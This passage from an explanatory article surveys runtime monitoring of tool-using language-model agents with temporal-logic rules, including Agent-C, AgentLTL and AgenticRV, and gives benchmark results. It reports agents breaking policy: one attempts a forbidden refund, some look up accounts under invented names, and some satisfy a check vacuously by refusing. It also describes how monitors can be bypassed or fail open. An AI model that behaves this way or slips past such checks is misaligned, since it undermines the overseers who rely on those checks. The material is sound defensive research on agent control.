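Each tree also starts from one prompt, whereas a proof about an aircraft network covers every input in a region. Small changes in wording can matter, as when Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete" or "contestant" and the probability of male-leaning text changed considerably. The planner is an exception because it has only 7,840 possible inputs. For the molecules, Spieker and colleagues say that their prompts were not a random sample of real use, so they report no population coverage. BEAVER can estimate how many prompts in a chosen collection are risky by sampling from it at random, but this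 adds a statistical step and the estimate applies only to that collection.

The method also requires the next-token probabilities, which outsiders can get only if the developer releases the network or provides them. Every verdict also depends on the labeller. If it mislabels a text, that text's whole probability is counted on the wrong side, and the interval does not allow for this error. In the plan example, if the labeller wrongly accepted `read`, `end`, the program would report an interval from 0.92 to 1, although the true probability is at most 0.70.

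## 2025 to 2026: temporal formulas over the actions of language-model agents

A shop's agent may write thousands of tokens while serving one customer, too many for a checker to explore the likely texts, but it may call only five or six tools. Each call is a short structured record of a tool's name and arguments, and it passes through software the shop controls. The shop can therefore check the calls even if another company runs the language model and keeps its weights and token probabilities private.

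Tool calls are also where an agent's decisions take effect. The agent may write that it will open a customer's record, but the record opens only when it calls `read`. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) therefore describe a session as a trace of tool calls and check temporal formulas against it. A monitor that reads only tool calls will not detect harm done by text alone, such as wrong advice to a customer.

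### One session, event by event

For the login rule, `(¬read) W login`, a monitor needs a three-state automaton that starts in `waiting`. A login moves it to `open` and a read moves it to `broken`, and it never leaves either of those states. For the notification rule, `G(refund → F notify)`, two states are enough. A refund moves the automaton from `clear` to `owed`, and a notification moves it back.

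Xiao and colleagues compile LTLf formulas into automata like these, with four verdicts. "Permanently satisfied" and "permanently violated" are the two final verdicts of a three-valued monitor. "Satisfied so far" and "violated so far" replace "undecided" and are the results that would hold if the session ended now. Their software blocks a call that would permanently violate a rule.

In the following session, the agent first tries to open the record too early. Each row shows the states that the automata would enter if the step went ahead:

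| Step | Login rule | Notification rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | `broken`, permanently violated | `clear`, satisfied so far | block |
| `login` | `open`, permanently satisfied | `clear`, satisfied so far | allow |
| `read` | `open`, permanently satisfied | `clear`, satisfied so far | allow |
| `refund` | `open`, permanently satisfied | `owed`, violated so far | allow |
| session ends | `open`, satisfied | `owed`, violated | report |

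The blocked call never runs, so the login automaton is still in `waiting` when the customer logs in. The monitor allows the refund because a notification could still follow, and it reports the missing notification only after the refund has been paid. The shop's software could keep a session open while the automaton is in `owed`. That would give the agent another chance to send the notification but would not force it to.

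Xiao and colleagues also let users attach an assumption to each rule, for example that a separate service supplies valid authorisation data. If the assumption fails, the monitor reports a fault in the agent's surroundings rather than a violation by the agent. They describe their results on four benchmarks as competitive with those of language-model judges and other safeguards, with a far shorter delay per call. The check uses no language model, so the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same record.

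### Checking a call as the language model writes it

An agent whose call is blocked has to work out what to do instead. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented Agent-C in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Agent-C checks each call before the language model has finished its turn and can make the model choose again.

One policy in their tests requires the agent to establish who the customer is before it looks at an order. Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic with explicit times. Slightly simplified, the rule becomes:

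```
for every time t with a call get_order_details(order),
there is an earlier time s with a call find_user_id_by_email
whose result is the ID of that order's owner
```

The last line prevents a logged-in customer from seeing someone else's order. The trace may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database with read-only functions.

For each proposed call, Agent-C gives the solver Z3 the specification and the trace with the new call added, leaving all later events open. Z3 then searches for a continuation that satisfies the specification. Agent-C allows the call if Z3 finds one and rejects it if Z3 proves that none exists, since the call would then permanently violate a rule. It also rejects the call if Z3 reaches no answer. This blocks forbidden calls even when the query is too hard for Z3, but it may also block permitted ones.

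How Agent-C responds to a rejection depends on its access to the language model. If the token probabilities are available, Agent-C returns to the start of the tool's name and regenerates the call, with a penalty that makes the same choice less likely. With a commercial model behind a web service, it has to send the whole prompt again, which uses more tokens. After a limited number of attempts, it stops retrying and adds an error message that the language model receives at its next step.

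The guarantee is weaker for rules about later events. Z3 accepts a refund because a notification could follow. If the agent then tries to finish without sending one, Agent-C ends the session with an error status. The theorem about compliant sessions covers only sessions that end without this status. A rule about a later call can refer to that call's arguments but not to its result, so a call to `notify` that returned an error would satisfy the notification rule.

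Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. They translated the written policies into rules themselves. For two commercial language models, the results were:

| Language model | Policy followed, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the policy, without and with Agent-C |
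|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

The conference page for *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives the same figures for policy compliance but lower ones for task completion, which rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Task completion improves by three to five percentage points in both versions.

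The 100% follows from the design, since the software runs only calls that the solver has accepted. It shows that the program worked on these tasks, but not that the formulas capture everything the policy means. The comparison with ordinary instructions is more informative. In one task, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account although the original payment came from a credit card. The policy in the prompt forbade this, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund. With Agent-C, it refused and transferred the customer to a human.

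Across several open-weight language models, agents without safeguards followed the policy 37.8% of the time on average. A language model that judged each call raised this to 73.8%, and an earlier rule-based system raised it to 82.3%. With one of the open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, the judge reduced the share of shop tasks completed within the policy from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C raised it to 53.3%.

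### One formula for scoring, blocking and training

Agent-C uses its rules to control calls. AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez presented in July 2026, uses the same formulas to score finished runs, block calls and reward an agent during training. Each formula gets a weight, and the score is

`1 − (weight of the violated formulas) / (weight of all formulas)`

The score depends on the chosen weights as well as the formulas. For example, if the shop gives the login rule a weight of 3 and the notification rule a weight of 1, a session that violates only the notification rule scores 0.75.

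Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on twelve kinds of procedure, with loops and branches. The tools had neutral names such as `tool_a` and did simple arithmetic, so a program could work out the correct trace and derive the formulas from it. There were three settings. In the first, nothing interfered with the agent. "Block and warn" stopped a violating call once but let it through if the agent repeated it. "Soft block" ended the run after three violations of the same formula. These are the average scores:

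| Language model | No blocking | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |

Block and warn improved compliance for five of the seven language models. The other two already had the highest scores without it. Ending the run early was riskier because the agent lost the chance to recover. The paper says that soft block was the worst setting for four models, but the published scores show this for only three.

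Agents often reached the correct answer without following the required procedure. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of these violations came from making calls in parallel when the procedure required them in sequence. This may be harmless in an arithmetic exercise, but it matters more when the first call is supposed to determine whether the second should happen.

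Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 300 simple examples, then tested it on 39 tasks that followed two patterns missing from the training data. Accuracy rose from 7.7% (3 correct answers) to 46.2% (18), and the compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803. On another 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names, accuracy rose by the same amount and the compliance score rose by 0.125.

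The larger benchmark of 360 tasks supports the result. Accuracy there rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. But the formulas supplied only half of the reward. A quarter came from correct answers and a quarter from similarity to the correct trace, so the formulas may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment also tested only one language model.

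A separate test on real code repositories shows that a model can satisfy a formula without answering the question. The formula required every name in the answer to appear in some tool's output. When Elkoussy and Perez told three language models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers satisfied the formula, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals. A refusal contains no names, so it satisfies the formula vacuously. At most 4.1% of answers in any setting were both correct and supported by the tools' output.

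### What recorded runs leave out

Before a shop lets a formula block anything, it can run the formula over old records and see how often it would have fired. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this in October 2026 with public collections of agent runs. They wrote five general rules in MFOTL, the first-order temporal logic with time limits. The rules cover destroying data, switching off protections, paying money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. Each requires an earlier approval, as in

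`G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))`

The largest collection, AgentDojo, contains both benign runs and runs under attack. For an agent based on GPT-4o, at least one rule fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and on 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%).

These results are a poor test of temporal logic, because the records contain no approvals. `O approved(a)` is never true, so a rule fires on every action of its type, whether or not anyone agreed to it. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where making payments is part of the job, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. The records also lack timestamps, so nobody can check a rule such as "approval within the last 24 hours". The researchers had to write their own logs to demonstrate such rules.

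Better logging alone would not supply the approvals. In AgentDojo the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve anything. In τ-bench the customer and the agent have a conversation, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the information's source and an approval number. They add that an approval field is useless if the user never gets a turn to approve.

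A more specific rule can use relevant history if the records contain it, but its verdicts are worthless if those records can't be trusted. One such rule raises an alarm only on payments to someone who never appeared as a payer or payee in earlier account data. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced alarms on benign banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This test had only 25 benign runs, but the rule also removed 75 alarms among 700 benign banking runs from many language models.

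The labelling function caused errors here too. It sorted tool calls into types by keyword and treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it also matched "Slack", the name of a messaging service in the benchmark. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. In another collection, the agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`, and the rule doesn't fire because the function counts the first call as an approval. The agent makes that call itself, so it doesn't show that a person agreed.

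Rules about actions have little to check when the harm is in the text. Many unsafe cases in R-Judge involve false information, bad advice or leaked private data, and the five rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

### When blocking prevents an effect

A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block, or whether the software could have stopped the action in time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) addresses the second question. It presents AgenticRV, software that connects different monitors to the same agent, and states the conditions under which their verdicts and blocks are reliable.

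A monitor usually receives only part of each event. The part it receives is sufficient if two histories that look the same to the monitor always have the same correct answer:

`view(h1) = view(h2) → answer(h1) = answer(h2)`

If two histories look the same to a monitor but only one satisfies the formula, the monitor cannot be right about both. Leaving out whole events can cause this problem as easily as leaving out details. Suppose a manager's approval is valid only for the next six steps. If the monitor skips database lookups, an approval from ten steps ago may appear to be four steps old and therefore still valid.

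Ferrando tested this with an agent that needed approval for a particular incident before it could send a report about it. With the full view, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without the incident's identity, they let one unsafe report through because they could not distinguish an approval for one incident from an approval for another. Without access to approvals, they blocked both safe reports.

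Even a correct verdict prevents nothing if the software can't act on it. Ferrando proves that no completed action breaks a safety rule if four conditions hold:

- Every action with a real effect passes through the checkpoint. A second route to the payment system would bypass it.
- The software checks and carries out one action at a time. If it checked two refunds at the same moment, both could pass a rule that allows one refund per session.
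- The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule, and it does so before the action starts.
- A rejection stops the action, and so does a failure of the monitor. Software that lets calls through when the monitor takes too long does not meet this condition.

The proof is by induction. At the start nothing has happened, so the rule holds. A blocked action leaves the history of effects unchanged, and an allowed action extends it without breaking the rule. The proof does not cover liveness properties.

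The proof concerns effects, not attempts. In the earlier session, the agent's first `read` was an attempt that had no effect. A monitor that applies `(¬read) W login` to attempts enters `broken` at that `read` and stays there, which correctly records what the agent tried to do. But if the same monitor also controls the calls and blocks whenever its rule is violated, it will block every later call, even after the customer logs in.

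A gate should instead check whether the current call is allowed given what has actually happened. Resetting the monitor after every block is not a safe substitute, because a reset can also erase approvals or withdrawals of approval. The shop can run one monitor on attempts for its audit and another on effects for control. For control, the label `login` should become true only when a login succeeds, while `read` must become true when the agent asks for the record, before it opens.

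Ferrando's other experiments are small demonstrations. In one, a temporal monitor checked approvals and a second monitor checked the text and destination of reports. Each monitor alone let through two of six unsafe requests, but together they let through none. Neither monitor blocked any of the 28 safe requests. Ferrando constructed these cases to test the software, so they don't show how often real agents make unsafe requests.

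### Safe success rate

An agent can obey every rule without finishing any task, so the *safe success rate* measures the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without any violation. The measure became prominent through *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which ran 2,970 τ-bench sessions with two language models of 9 and 20 billion parameters.

In one setting, the agent proposed each call and the same language model then acted as a verifier, with the shop's or airline's policy in its prompt. It could reject the call and give a reason, and the agent could revise it. No temporal formula was involved. For the larger language model on the shop tasks, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the proposed calls that broke the policy. Few tasks ended both safely and correctly:

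| Language model and tasks | All successes, without and with the policy verifier | Safe successes, without and with the policy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

Another setting, in which the verifier did not see the policy, produced the only safe success rate above 5%, at 5.3%.

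The safe success rate (SSR) was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with the policy verifier. These figures do not support the survey by Dantas and colleagues, which summarises the result as "Enforcement reduces SSR". The measurable drawback was extra computation, since the settings with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues mainly mean this by a "verifier tax", whereas the survey uses the term for the gap between blocked actions and safe tasks.

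Most violations were invented identifiers. In one shop session without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up an account under a made-up name and postcode. The tool accepted them, and the task counted as a success. Nothing had blocked the agent in this session, although the survey describes inventions like this as a way around blocked calls.

For the larger language model, 93.7% of all shop sessions contained an invented identifier. The three settings were equally large, so the share must have been at least 81% even with the policy verifier. That is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94.1% of forbidden calls. Either the 94.1% figure excludes most invented identifiers, or the audit included attempts that the verifier had blocked. In the second case, a session with an invented identifier would count as unsafe even if the verifier had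 blocked the call.

Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the verifier's judgement with a program that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool call returned it. A first-order temporal formula can express this:

`G ∀u (uses(u) → O returned(u))`

The rule would also have to accept the customer's messages as a source for details the customer supplies, such as an email address.

Agent-C's results suggest that strict blocking need not lead to such low rates. Kamath and colleagues also report a safe success rate, since they count a task as completed only if the agent followed the policy. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 75.2%, and Qwen3-32B had a rate of 53.3% on the shop tasks. The two studies used different language models and defined violations differently, so the difference in their rates does not measure the advantage of a solver over a language-model verifier.

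Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", their lowest rating, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. They rate it so low because it comes from one study using one benchmark, and no one has replicated that study. They give the same rating to the evidence that temporal rules enforced at run time achieve 100% compliance, which comes from two studies in narrow domains, including the study of Agent-C.
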